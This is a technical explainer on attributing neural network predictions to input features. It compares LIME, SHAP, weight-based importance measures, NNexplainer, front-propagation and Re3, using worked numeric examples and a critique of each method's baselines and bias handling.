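# Explaining neural network predictions by propagating contributions through the weights

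## Dividing one prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a trained machine learning model by assigning a number to each feature of the input, which might be a photograph or a patient's record. This number, called the feature's contribution or attribution score, is the signed share of the output that the method credits to the feature. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give a medical example. When a model predicts that a patient is healthy, the contributions can show whether the prediction rests on relevant clinical information or on a spurious feature that correlated with health in the training data.

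Some attribution methods work by propagation, computing contributions from the network's weights and the values the input produces inside it, without fitting a simpler model to imitate the network. The contributions describe the network, not the outside world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading contributions as causes, because the effect of changing a patient's blood pressure depends on how the body works, and dividing up the model's output doesn't reveal that without further assumptions.

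### The parts of a network

A feedforward neural network is a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit applies a fixed function to it and passes the result, its activation, to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input.

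The layers are useful only if the fixed function is nonlinear. A unit with a linear function is an ordinary linear regression, as Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020) point out in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, and a two-layer network of such units also reduces to a single regression. A common nonlinear choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit with inputs a₁, a₂, … therefore computes max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b).

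A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, which can take any value. A final function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit of one chosen class. Probabilities are awkward for this purpose because softmax divides by a total over all classes, so the probability of one class can rise just because the logit of another class fell.

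A network with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output is small enough to compute by hand. For the input (2, 1) its hidden units take these values:

| Unit | Weights | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | 1 | 2·2 − 1·1 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1·2 + 1·1 − 1 = 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | 0 | −1·2 + 1·1 + 0 = −1 | 0 | 1 |

The output unit has no bias and no ReLU, so the output is 2·4 − 1·2 + 1·0 = 6. Computing the output from an input in this way is called a forward pass. The third unit is off for this input because ReLU replaces its pre-activation of −1 with zero. For the input (1, 2), its pre-activation is 1, so it is on.

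### Contribution and sensitivity

A linear model's prediction is easy to divide among its inputs because it is a sum of one term per feature, plus a constant: f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The contribution of feature i is its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, use this case to distinguish global from local explanation. The weights are global because they hold for every input, while the products are local because they depend on the values in one input.

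The weight wᵢ is also the derivative of the output with respect to feature i. It measures the model's sensitivity to the feature, meaning how much the output changes per unit of change in that feature, which is easy to confuse with the feature's contribution. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a linear classifier whose weights are (2, 2). The inputs (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both give an output of 4, and the derivative is 2 for both features in both cases, so sensitivity cannot distinguish the two predictions. The contributions do differ, since they are 6 and −2 for the first input and −2 and 6 for the second. The positive output is therefore due to the first feature for the first input and to the second feature for the second input.

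The two quantities also have different units. Changing a length from metres to centimetres and adjusting the weight to match divides the derivative by 100 but leaves the product of weight and value unchanged. A feature whose value is zero contributes nothing, however sensitive the model is to it.

In Landecker and colleagues' example, the contributions add up to the output, a property called completeness or conservation. When the model has a bias b, the products wᵢxᵢ add up to f(x) − b. Since b is the output for an input of all zeros, the products account for the difference between two outputs. The general form, as in *The Explanation Game* (2019), is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + …. Here φ₀ is a reference output, typically the model's average output or its output for a neutral input such as an empty text, and the other terms are the contributions. Completeness constrains only the total, so a rule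 that credited everything to the first feature would satisfy it.

### Why a nonlinear network has no single division

The linear recipe extends to any additive model, one whose output is a sum of separate functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Landecker and colleagues adopt a definition by Poulin and colleagues in which feature i contributes fᵢ(xᵢ). Networks with hidden layers are generally not additive, because a hidden unit combines several features before applying its nonlinear function.

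A single ReLU unit is enough to show the difficulty. The unit f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 when both features are zero. Starting from zero, raising the first feature to 1 leaves the output at 0, and then raising the second to 1 brings the output to 1, so the entire output is attributed to the second feature. In the opposite order, it is attributed to the first. Starting from (1, 1), setting either feature alone to zero reduces the output to 0, which suggests contributions of 1 and 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1. Multiplying each feature by the output's derivative with respect to that feature also gives 1 and 1, with the bias of −1 not assigned to either feature.

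The divisions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (½, ½) all satisfy completeness. Symmetry favours the even split here because the two features play identical roles, but it doesn't help choose a division when the weights differ. Sarpong and Commey conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method rests on assumptions. They trace disagreements between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to take from the reference to the input, which nearby inputs to sample, and which quantity to conserve from layer to layer. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two methods gives the correct division.

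Another approach is to replace the network, near the input, with its best linear approximation and divide that. Samek and colleagues write the approximation as a sum over features, multiplying each feature's derivative by the difference between the feature's value and its value at a nearby point where the output is zero. This works for simple models with limited nonlinearity. In deep networks the derivative becomes erratic, and the number of places where it jumps can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with depth. When Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, an image classifier, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output did. A suitable nearby point is also hard to find, and the search may end at an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original to a person but produces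 a drastically different output.

### Surrogate models and Shapley values

Another approach is to explain a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the network. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME recodes the input as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It removes random selections of these parts and runs the original model on each altered version. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a small number of parts and giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. LIME needs no access to the original model's weights, so it works for any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a support vector machine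 that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject.

A surrogate can differ from the model it stands for. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They regard LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance*, Palczewska, Markowska-Kaczmar and Neagu (2021) trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to mimic a neural network. They trusted the forest's contributions only where these indicated the same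 class as the network, which for well-trained networks happened in about 80 percent of cases on average. Even then, the contributions may not explain the network's prediction, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

Shapley values deal with the problem of order by averaging. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in which the features are the players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

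φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out. The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set, and the factor in front is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features of S come before i. For the single ReLU unit above, with absent features at zero, the formula gives each feature one half.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among additive attributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The first is local accuracy, their name for completeness. The second is that a missing feature gets no contribution. The third, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same regardless of the other features. The proof takes v as given, but v has to be chosen, because most models cannot run with an input missing and there are different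 ways to fill it in. SHAP takes the expected output given the features that are present. Drawing the absent features from a reference distribution, without regard to the present ones, gives the same result only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note. The choice matters even for a linear model. With independent features, SHAP gives wᵢ times the difference between the feature and its average, whereas the simple recipe gives wᵢxᵢ.

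Computing Shapley values exactly requires a sum over every subset of features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, with the samples weighted so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Both methods run the network many times to explain one prediction, and they use only its inputs and outputs.

### Importance measures built from weights alone

Researchers were trying to estimate the importance of inputs directly from a network's weights before LIME existed. Garson's algorithm, from 1991, and the connection weight approach, which Olden and Jackson proposed in 2002, both became standard in fields such as ecology.

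Olden's measure multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the products. In the small network above, the first input scores 2·2 + 1·(−1) + (−1)·1 = 2 and the second scores (−1)·2 + 1·(−1) + 1·1 = −2. Garson's algorithm uses absolute values. In the form that Mendez and colleagues give, it computes each input's share of the absolute path products through a hidden unit, then adds these shares over all hidden units. The unit's output weight is in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, so it cancels. Scaled to add up to one, the scores of the two inputs are 0.56 and 0.44. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives a different version that multiplies each share by the absolute output weight, which changes the scores to 0.58 and 0.42. Neither version can show whether an input raises or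 lowers the output. The guide to the NeuralNetTools package on CRAN, the software archive for the R language, mentions this limitation and the algorithm's restriction to one hidden layer.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested such measures on simulated data, for which they knew the true importance of each variable. The ranking from connection weights had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other approaches. Garson's algorithm, the most common in the ecological literature, did worst. This is good evidence that Olden's measure can rank variables across a whole dataset, but it does not extend to single predictions, because the scores do not depend on the input. Palczewska and colleagues object to importance measures because two patients may be at risk of cancer for different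 reasons, which one ranking for the entire model cannot reflect.

Mendez and colleagues show that the path sums are exactly the coefficients a two-layer network would have if its units were linear. Without ReLU, the small network would compute 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 3, which is 5 for the input (2, 1). The actual output is 6, because ReLU replaced the third unit's −1 with zero. Olden's measure still counts the two paths through that unit, although nothing passed along them. An explanation of the 6 has to take into account which units were on, and the activations from a single forward pass show this.

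## NNexplainer: contributions computed forward from the input

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) introduced NNexplainer, an algorithm that uses these activations. It follows the input values through the network from the first layer to the last and records how much of each unit's activation came from each feature. Oh wrote it for tabular data, such as a table with one row per patient and one column per feature, because Oh considered neural network predictions for such data still harder to explain than image classifications.

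### How the calculation works

Oh starts from the linear recipe, in which each feature contributes its weight times its value. A unit applies a nonlinear function to the sum of these terms, so the terms may not add up to its activation. To make them add up, Oh multiplies each term by the transformation rate, which is the unit's activation divided by its weighted sum. For a ReLU unit, the rate is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, the rate is either 1 or that constant. If the weighted sum is zero, Oh sets the rate to 0.

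In a network with hidden layers, NNexplainer stores the contributions in a matrix with one row per unit and one column per feature. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run a forward pass and compute the transformation rate of every unit.
2. Write the input values on the diagonal of a square matrix and put zeros everywhere else, since each input value so far comes only from its own feature.
3. Multiply this matrix by the weights of the first layer, which gives every unit in that layer a row of weighted values.
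4. Multiply each row by the transformation rate of its unit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each later layer. The row of the output unit contains the contributions.

In symbols, C₀ = diag(x) and Cₗ = diag(TRₗ) · Wₗᵀ · Cₗ₋₁, where Wₗ holds the weights of layer l and TRₗ its transformation rates. For the small network and the input (2, 1), the steps give these values:

| Unit | Weighted values of the two features | Transformation rate | Row after scaling | Output weight | Share of the output |
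|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, −1 | 1 | 4, −1 | 2 | 8, −2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | −1 | −2, −1 |
| 3 | −2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 |

Summing the last column gives contributions of 6 and −3. Unlike Olden's measure, this calculation excludes paths through the third unit, which was off. The derivatives of the output with respect to the two features are 3 and −3, so the result equals gradient × input, which is each feature's value multiplied by its derivative.

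The intermediate rows also show effects that largely cancel out in the final row. *Algorithm 1 (NNexplainer) Example*, the supplement to Oh's article, works through a network with four inputs, two hidden units and an output of 0.229. The contributions are 0.078, 0.005, 0.135 and 0.011. (The supplement prints 0.315 for the third feature, but only 0.135 fits its arithmetic and the total.) The second feature's contribution is small because it adds 0.03 to the output through one hidden unit and subtracts 0.025 through the other.

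### Where the biases go

The scores 6 and −3 add up to 3, but the small network's output is 6. The biases contribute the other 3. The first unit has a bias of 1 and an output weight of 2, so its bias contributes 2. The second unit has a bias of −1 and an output weight of −1, so its bias contributes 1.

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, point out that attribution methods usually overlook this part of the output, although it noticeably affects whether predictions are correct. For any single input, a ReLU network gives the same output as some linear model wx + b. Wang and colleagues stress that the constant b depends on the weights as well as the biases. It also depends on which units are on. In the small network, b is 3 for the input (2, 1) but 2 for the input (0, 0), where the second unit is off. In an ordinary linear model, the bias equals the output for an input of all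 zeros, but here that output is 2 rather than 3. The scores 6 and −3 therefore add up to 3, while the outputs for the two inputs differ by 6 − 2 = 4.

One solution is to report the 3 separately, as an amount that belongs to no feature. Another is to spread each unit's bias over its inputs in proportion to their weighted values. The first unit's weighted values, 4 and −1, add up to 3, and the bias raises this to 4, so spreading multiplies both values by 4/3. The second unit's weighted values, 2 and 1, also add up to 3, but its activation is 2, so its values are multiplied by 2/3. The scores at the output become 9.33 and −3.33, which add up to 6.

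Spreading the biases restores completeness but can reverse the signs of contributions. For the input (0.25, 1), the first unit's weighted values are 0.5 and −1, which add up to −0.5. The bias of 1 lifts the pre-activation to 0.5. Spreading therefore multiplies both weighted values by −1, so the feature that raised the pre-activation gets a score of −0.5 and the feature that lowered it gets a score of 1. The whole network outputs 1.5 for this input. With the biases reported separately, the contributions are 0.5 and −2, plus 3 from the biases. With the biases spread, they are −1.3 and 2.8. The derivatives of the output are 2 and −2, so a small increase in the first feature raises the output, even though spreading gives that feature a negative score. When a unit's weighted values nearly cancel, spreading divides by a number close to zero and produces very large scores of opposite sign.

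None of Oh's equations contains a bias, and the algorithm takes only the input values, the weight matrices and the number of layers. In Oh's main experiment the contributions add up to the prediction, which would be a coincidence if the network had biases and NNexplainer ignored them. Either the network has no biases, or the transformation rate spreads them over the features by comparing an activation that includes the bias with a weighted sum that leaves it out. Oh does not specify which. Anyone who applies NNexplainer to a network with biases first has to decide how to treat them, because the choice can change whether a feature appears to raise or lower the prediction.

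Wang and colleagues handle the biases in a separate calculation called bias back-propagation. It works backward from the output layer, assigning each layer's bias to the units that feed into that layer and combining this with the bias terms from the layers already processed. The gradient gives w and this calculation gives b, which together recover the full linear model. They report that the scores for b complement the gradient as an explanation. Keeping the two sets of scores separate also avoids the sign reversal above, because neither set changes the other.

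### The Boston housing experiment

Oh tested NNexplainer on the Boston housing data, which describe districts in and around the city by 13 features. The task is to predict the median value of owner-occupied homes in thousands of dollars. Oh trained a network of leaky ReLU units whose predictions on the test data were off by about 2.33, or $2,330, on average. For one district the network predicted 29.06, which NNexplainer divided mainly among eight features:

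| Feature | Meaning | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm | average number of rooms per dwelling | 6.849 | 71.67 |
| ptratio | pupils per teacher | 18.4 | −24.98 |
| b | an index based on the share of Black residents | 396.9 | 20.61 |
| age | percentage of owner-occupied homes built before 1940 | 70.3 | −13.05 |
| dis | distance to employment centres | 3.183 | −10.33 |
| lstat | percentage of residents classed as "lower status" | 7.53 | −8.56 |
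| tax | property tax rate per $10,000 | 222 | −4.22 |
| nox | concentration of nitric oxides | 0.472 | −2.74 |

The other five features contribute between −0.20 and 0.54 each. The positive contributions add up to about 93 and the negative ones to about −64, so most of these amounts cancel, leaving the prediction of 29.06. The number of rooms alone contributes more than twice the predicted price.

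Oh also built a plot with a slider for each feature. Moving a slider recalculates the prediction and the contributions. As lstat increased from 7.53 to 13.91 and then to 18.55, the relative influence of lstat and b increased while that of rm decreased. Oh takes this as evidence that the features interact. The inference is sound, because in an additive model a change in lstat would not change the other features' contributions, so the relative influence of b and rm would have risen or fallen together.

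### How a zero reference can reverse a sign

Oh ran LIME and SHAP on the same district for comparison. SHAP takes the difference between the district's prediction, 29.06, and the average prediction, 23.177, and divides this 5.88 among the features. It gives lstat a contribution of +2.14, whereas NNexplainer gives it −8.56. The signs also differ for indus, the share of land that non-retail businesses occupy, which gets −1.02 from SHAP and +0.54 from NNexplainer.

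These results can differ in sign even if both methods capture the same response to lstat, because they measure contributions from different baselines. Oh uses 0 as the baseline of the output, and a feature with a value of zero contributes nothing, so NNexplainer in effect compares the district with one where every feature is zero. Suppose the price fell by 1 for every percentage point of lstat and the average lstat were 12. A value of 7.53 would then contribute −7.53 measured from zero, but −(7.53 − 12) = +4.47 measured from the average. Both numbers describe the same model, in which a higher lstat lowers the price, and the second is positive because this district's lstat is below average. Measured from zero, lstat could never have a positive contribution in this model, however low its value.

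The score of −8.56 is misleading for a reader who wants to know why the predicted price is above average, because a low lstat is one of the reasons. The same confusion could arise in lending, which Oh suggests as a possible use. An applicant with smaller debts than almost all other applicants might learn that debt counted against the application. Oh does warn that the numbers from NNexplainer, LIME and SHAP mean different things and need careful interpretation.

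Zero is a strange reference for many of these features. For example, no dwelling has zero rooms. The index b is 1000(Bk − 0.63)², where Bk is the share of Black residents in a town, so it is zero when that share is 63 percent and 396.9 when there are no Black residents. The contribution of 20.61 therefore compares a town without Black residents with a town where they are a majority. In addition, Oh rescaled the data to run from 0 to 1, which makes the reference the lowest value in the data instead.

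The choice of zero affects the size of the scores as well as their signs. A linear model that multiplies a temperature in Celsius by 2 and adds 10 predicts 50 at 20 degrees, and the temperature contributes 40 of that. Rewriting the model for Fahrenheit does not change any prediction, but the temperature now contributes 75.6 and the constant −25.6. Oh's claim that the contributions are absolute and keep the same meaning from one model to another is hard to accept, since two models that make the same predictions can produce different scores.

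A feature can also score highly because its values are far from zero. Oh measured the importance of each feature to the whole network by permuting its values across the dataset and recording how much the error grew. Permuting lstat increased the average error most, by 3.0, followed by dis and rm. In the explanation of the single district, five features, including ptratio and age, have larger contributions than lstat. One district may well differ from the dataset as a whole, but the two methods also use different baselines. Permutation replaces a feature's value with values from other districts, whereas NNexplainer measures from zero, and no school has a ptratio of zero.

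### Classifiers and softmax

For a classifier, the final matrix has one row per class, and each feature supports or opposes each class. Oh omits the last scaling step here, which would use the transformation rate of softmax, because softmax produces values between 0 and 1, making the influence of individual features hard to see in a plot. The contributions therefore break down the logits rather than the probabilities.

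A more serious reason to leave softmax out is that it can reverse the signs of the contributions. Suppose three classes have logits of 2, −1 and −3. Softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.047, so its transformation rate would be 0.047 divided by −1, or −0.047. Multiplying the contributions by this rate would make every feature that supports the class appear to oppose it. A ratio based on one unit's own weighted sum also cannot account for the other classes' logits.

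Oh's example network sorts samples into three classes by their chemical measurements. It assigned one sample to class 2, although the sample's value for proline, an amino acid, opposed classes 1 and 2 and supported class 0. Magnesium also strongly supported class 0, but two other features opposed it just as clearly, so its total was low. A reader has to compare each feature's contributions to two classes to see why one won over the other. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a feature that lowers the logits of classes 1 and 2 by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between them.

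### Stability, correctness and the black box

Oh gives several reasons to prefer NNexplainer to LIME and SHAP. It needs only the trained weights and a forward calculation, and Oh says its running time is proportional to that of the prediction itself. It also gives the same explanation every time, while the results of LIME and SHAP can vary with the local model or the random samples. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, the referees of the original manuscript wanted more evidence. One asked for statistics on stability, for example across several runs or datasets. Another wanted a more thorough study of the accuracy of the explanations, and a third called the Boston data deprecated and suggested replacing it. The journal accepted the article after one revision.

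NNexplainer uses no random samples, so two runs on the same network and input give the same scores. Repeatability does not make the scores correct, since a method that credited everything to the first feature would be equally repeatable. It does not make them unique either, because the biases can be reported separately or spread over the features, and these two repeatable choices give different scores.

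Stability can also mean that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Oh criticises LIME for failing to ensure this, but NNexplainer has the same weakness. In the small network, the third unit switches on when the second feature exceeds the first. Moving the input from (2, 1.99) to (2, 2.01) changes the output only from 3.03 to 2.98. But if biases are left out of the contributions, the first feature's score drops from 6 to 4, even though its value stays at 2.

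The jumps can be far larger with other nonlinear functions. Oh considers the method suitable for all feedforward networks, and some of these use the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and outputs 0.5 for a weighted sum of zero. If a sigmoid unit has weighted values of 1 and −0.99, its transformation rate is about 50 and the scores are about 50.2 and −49.7. If the second weighted value changes to −1.01, the scores become about −49.7 and 50.2, although the unit's activation barely changes. The transformation rate stays bounded near a weighted sum of zero only for functions that turn zero into zero, as ReLU and leaky ReLU do when there is no bias.

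Oh argues that NNexplainer is reliable because it follows the network's own calculation and preserves each feature's share at every unit up to the output. But spreading the biases also preserves these shares, and for the input (0.25, 1) it gave both features the wrong sign compared with the derivatives. An argument about how the method is built cannot replace a test of faithfulness, in which a researcher changes a feature and checks whether the network responds as the scores suggest. Oh reports no such test. The sliders could have been used for one, but Oh used them only to show how the contributions change.

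Another of Oh's experiments shows why such a test would be useful. Oh trained a random forest on the housing data, then trained a network to imitate the forest and explained the forest through this network. The two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.97. For the same district as before, the number of rooms lowered the price in the imitating network but raised it by 71.67 in the original network. Oh concludes that random forests and neural networks follow different prediction rules. Another possible explanation is that the imitating network, like any surrogate model, reached almost the same outputs as the forest in a different way. The negative score is surprising because the number of rooms has a correlation of 0.695 with the price in the data. Changing the number of rooms in the forest's input and observing its prediction would have helped settle the matter.

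This result weakens Oh's claim that a network is "no longer a black box" with NNexplainer. The scores split one prediction among the inputs according to a fixed rule, and in a ReLU network without biases they also show how the output responds to small changes. They do not show how the network would respond to a larger change that switches units on or off.

Oh restricts NNexplainer to tabular data and feedforward networks. He leaves convolutional networks, which are common for images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences, to further research. The same steps would apply in principle to convolutional layers, because they also compute weighted sums. But many recurrent networks multiply activations by one another, and NNexplainer has no rule for dividing such a product between the features that produced the activations.

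## Front-propagation and Re3: one linear function for one input

NNexplainer's scores can jump when a sigmoid unit's weighted sum is close to zero, because the transformation rate divides by that sum. *Front-propagation Algorithm* (Viaña, 2024) avoids the division by using the slope of the activation function instead. Its method, front-propagation, produces a linear function of the features, with one coefficient per feature and a constant. This function equals the network's output for the chosen input.

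### Tangent lines, layer by layer

A tangent line touches a curve at one point and has the same slope as the curve there. If a unit with the activation function g has the pre-activation s₀ for the chosen input, its tangent line is

q(s) = m·s + n, where m = g′(s₀) and n = g(s₀) − m·s₀.

Front-propagation uses the pre-activations from a forward pass and builds up the linear function in four steps:

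1. Write the pre-activation of each unit in the first layer as a function of the features. This function is already linear, with the unit's weights as coefficients and its bias as the constant.
2. Substitute the function into the unit's tangent line. This multiplies the coefficients and the constant by m and then adds n to the constant.
3. Store the coefficients in a matrix with one row per unit and one column per feature.
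4. Combine the rows using the weights of the next layer, add that layer's biases to the constants, and repeat from step 2 until the output layer.

In symbols, Mₗ = diag(mₗ) · Wₗ · Mₗ₋₁, where each row of Wₗ holds the weights into one unit, mₗ holds the slopes, and M₀ is the identity matrix. Oh's recursion has the same form but starts from the input values and uses transformation rates instead of slopes. Viaña suggests multiplying the final coefficients by the input values to get contributions.

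The coefficients are the derivatives of the output with respect to the features. The matrix products apply the chain rule, multiplying the weights and slopes along each path and adding up the paths. This procedure is called forward-mode automatic differentiation. Back-propagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in neural networks, multiplies the same factors in the opposite order, starting from the output. Both orders give the same derivatives, so the contributions from front-propagation are identical to gradient × input. Viaña emphasises that the calculation needs only one pass through the network.

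NNexplainer gave scores of about 50 and −50 to the sigmoid unit's weighted values of 1 and −0.99. The slope at this input is 0.25, so front-propagation gives contributions of 0.25 and −0.2475 and a constant of 0.5. Changing the second weighted value to −1.01 barely affects these numbers.

Slopes are less informative where the activation function levels off. A sigmoid unit with a pre-activation of 10 outputs 0.99995, but its slope there is only 0.00005. Almost the entire activation therefore goes into the constant, and almost none is attributed to the features that drove the unit close to its maximum.

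### Three tests with nearby points

Viaña tested the software package front-prop on three trained networks, one that made credit decisions, one that predicted diabetes and one that predicted temperatures. For each chosen input, Viaña added random noise to every feature to create 1,000 nearby points, then computed the output at each point with both the network and the linear function. A "proximity threshold" of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 limited how far the points could deviate from the input.

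In scatter plots of the two outputs, the points closest to the input lay along the diagonal, where the outputs are equal, and more distant points spread away from it. Viaña concludes that the linear function is a reliable approximation near the input. The plots show only one or two inputs per task, and Viaña gives no error figures, so it is hard to judge how quickly the approximation worsens with distance from the input.

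Agreement close to the input was also expected, because a tangent approximates any smooth function near the point where they touch. The plots therefore mainly confirm that the software computes the derivatives correctly. They do not support Viaña's claim that the linear function is the "underlying true reasoning of the network", because an untrained network with random weights also has a tangent at every input and would pass the same test.

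### Why the function is exact for ReLU networks

With sigmoid units, the linear function usually equals the network only at the chosen input, but with ReLU units it can equal the network over a whole region. A ReLU unit that is on has the tangent line q(s) = s, which equals ReLU for all positive s. A unit that is off has the tangent line q(s) = 0, which equals ReLU for all negative s. Replacing the units with their tangent lines therefore leaves the network's output unchanged as long as no unit switches on or off.

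Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derived a formula for this linear function as part of a method named OpenBox. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, use the same idea in a method named Re3, short for ReLU Region Reasoning. Re3 records a mask for each hidden layer, which is a list with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For a network with two hidden layers and masks S₁ and S₂, the output is f(x) = Ax + D, where

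A = W₃ · diag(S₂) · W₂ · diag(S₁) · W₁

D = b₃ + W₃ · diag(S₂) · b₂ + W₃ · diag(S₂) · W₂ · diag(S₁) · b₁.

The matrices diag(S₁) and diag(S₂) remove every path through a unit that is off. The rest of the network reduces to one weight matrix, A, and one bias vector, D. OpenBox also covers other piecewise linear activation functions, such as leaky ReLU. For these it records which piece each unit is on and uses that piece's slope and intercept.

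The small network has one hidden layer, and for the input (2, 1) its mask is (1, 1, 0). The collapsed weights and bias are

A = 2·(2, −1) + (−1)·(1, 1) + 0·(−1, 1) = (3, −3)

D = 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) + 0 = 3.

The network therefore computes 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. For the input (2, 1), the contributions are 6 and −3, the same as NNexplainer gives with the biases kept separate, and the bias term is 3.

Chu and colleagues explain a prediction with the coefficients, here 3 and −3, so all inputs that share a mask get the same explanation. Re3 multiplies the coefficients by the input values, so the contributions differ from one input to the next.

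### Contributions to a probability

Barua and colleagues also divide the probability of a class among the features. They multiply each feature's contributions to the logits by the derivatives of softmax, which depend on every class's logit. A feature that raises only one class's logit therefore always gets a positive contribution to that class's probability, which avoids the sign reversal that the transformation rate of softmax would cause.

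They describe these contributions as exact, but the linear formula is exact only for the logits. Softmax is nonlinear, so its derivatives describe only small changes. Suppose the small network's output of 6 is the logit of one class and the logit of the only other class is always 0. The first class then has a probability of 0.998, and the derivative of this probability with respect to the class's logit is 0.0025. The two features get contributions of 0.015 and −0.007, which together with the bias term add up to about 0.015 rather than 0.998. The scores show that small changes would hardly affect the probability, but not how much of it each feature accounts for.

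### Where the function stops holding

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) defines a unit's boundary as the set of inputs for which its pre-activation is zero. These boundaries divide the input space into linear regions, and the network computes a single linear function inside each region. Neighbouring regions occasionally share a function, for example when an entire layer is off in both.

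The small network has three boundaries, which are straight lines in the plane of its two inputs. They create seven regions, although three units have eight possible combinations of on and off. No input turns the second unit on and the other two off. Four of the regions have these functions:

| Example input | Units that are on | Linear function | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 2 | 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 | 6 |
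| (2, 2.5) | 1, 2, 3 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 | 2 |
| (0.25, 0) | 1 | 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 | 3 |
| (−2, 1) | 3 | −x₁ + x₂ | 3 |

The function from the first row gives 6 − 7.5 + 3 = 1.5 for the input (2, 2.5), but the network outputs 2. The missing 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is off for (2, 1) and on for (2, 2.5).

Chu and colleagues prove that every region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two inputs in the same region never leaves it. This is because each pre-activation is a linear function of the input as long as the masks stay the same, so each unit confines the region to one side of a flat boundary. To check whether the formula still holds after a change to the input, one can run a forward pass on the new input and compare the masks, although that pass already gives the new output. If the masks match, the formula holds at every point on the line between the two inputs.

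### The distance to the nearest boundary

A different check uses only the original input. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute the distance from an input to a unit's boundary as

|z| / ‖∇z‖,

where z is the unit's pre-activation and ‖∇z‖ is the length of the vector of its derivatives with respect to the input features. The smallest distance over all hidden units is the radius within which no unit can switch. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) notes that only units with nonzero derivatives matter here. For the input (2, 1), the distances in the small network are 4/√5 = 1.79, 2/√2 = 1.41 and 1/√2 = 0.71, so the third unit sets the limit at 0.71.

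This limit applies to the worst direction. The input reaches the third unit's boundary after the second feature alone rises by 1, but it never reaches a boundary if only the first feature rises. For the input (100, 1), the formula and the network both give 300.

Barua and colleagues use such distances to measure how far users can change an input in a what-if analysis. They trained networks on the Iris data, which describe 150 flowers of three species by four measurements, and computed each test flower's distance to the nearest boundary. After standardising the measurements, they reported the percentage of test flowers that could be changed by a given amount in any direction without crossing a boundary. For a change of 0.5, this was 26.7 percent with one hidden layer, 23.3 percent with two and 6.7 percent (2 of the 30 test flowers) with three. The median distance was 0.145 with two layers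 and 0.109 with three.

The figures for the deeper networks are questionable because Barua and colleagues divide a unit's pre-activation by the length of its weight vector. This is correct in the first layer, where a unit's weights are its derivatives with respect to the features. In later layers, the weights apply to the previous layer's activations, so the formula measures how far those activations have to move rather than how far the input has to move.

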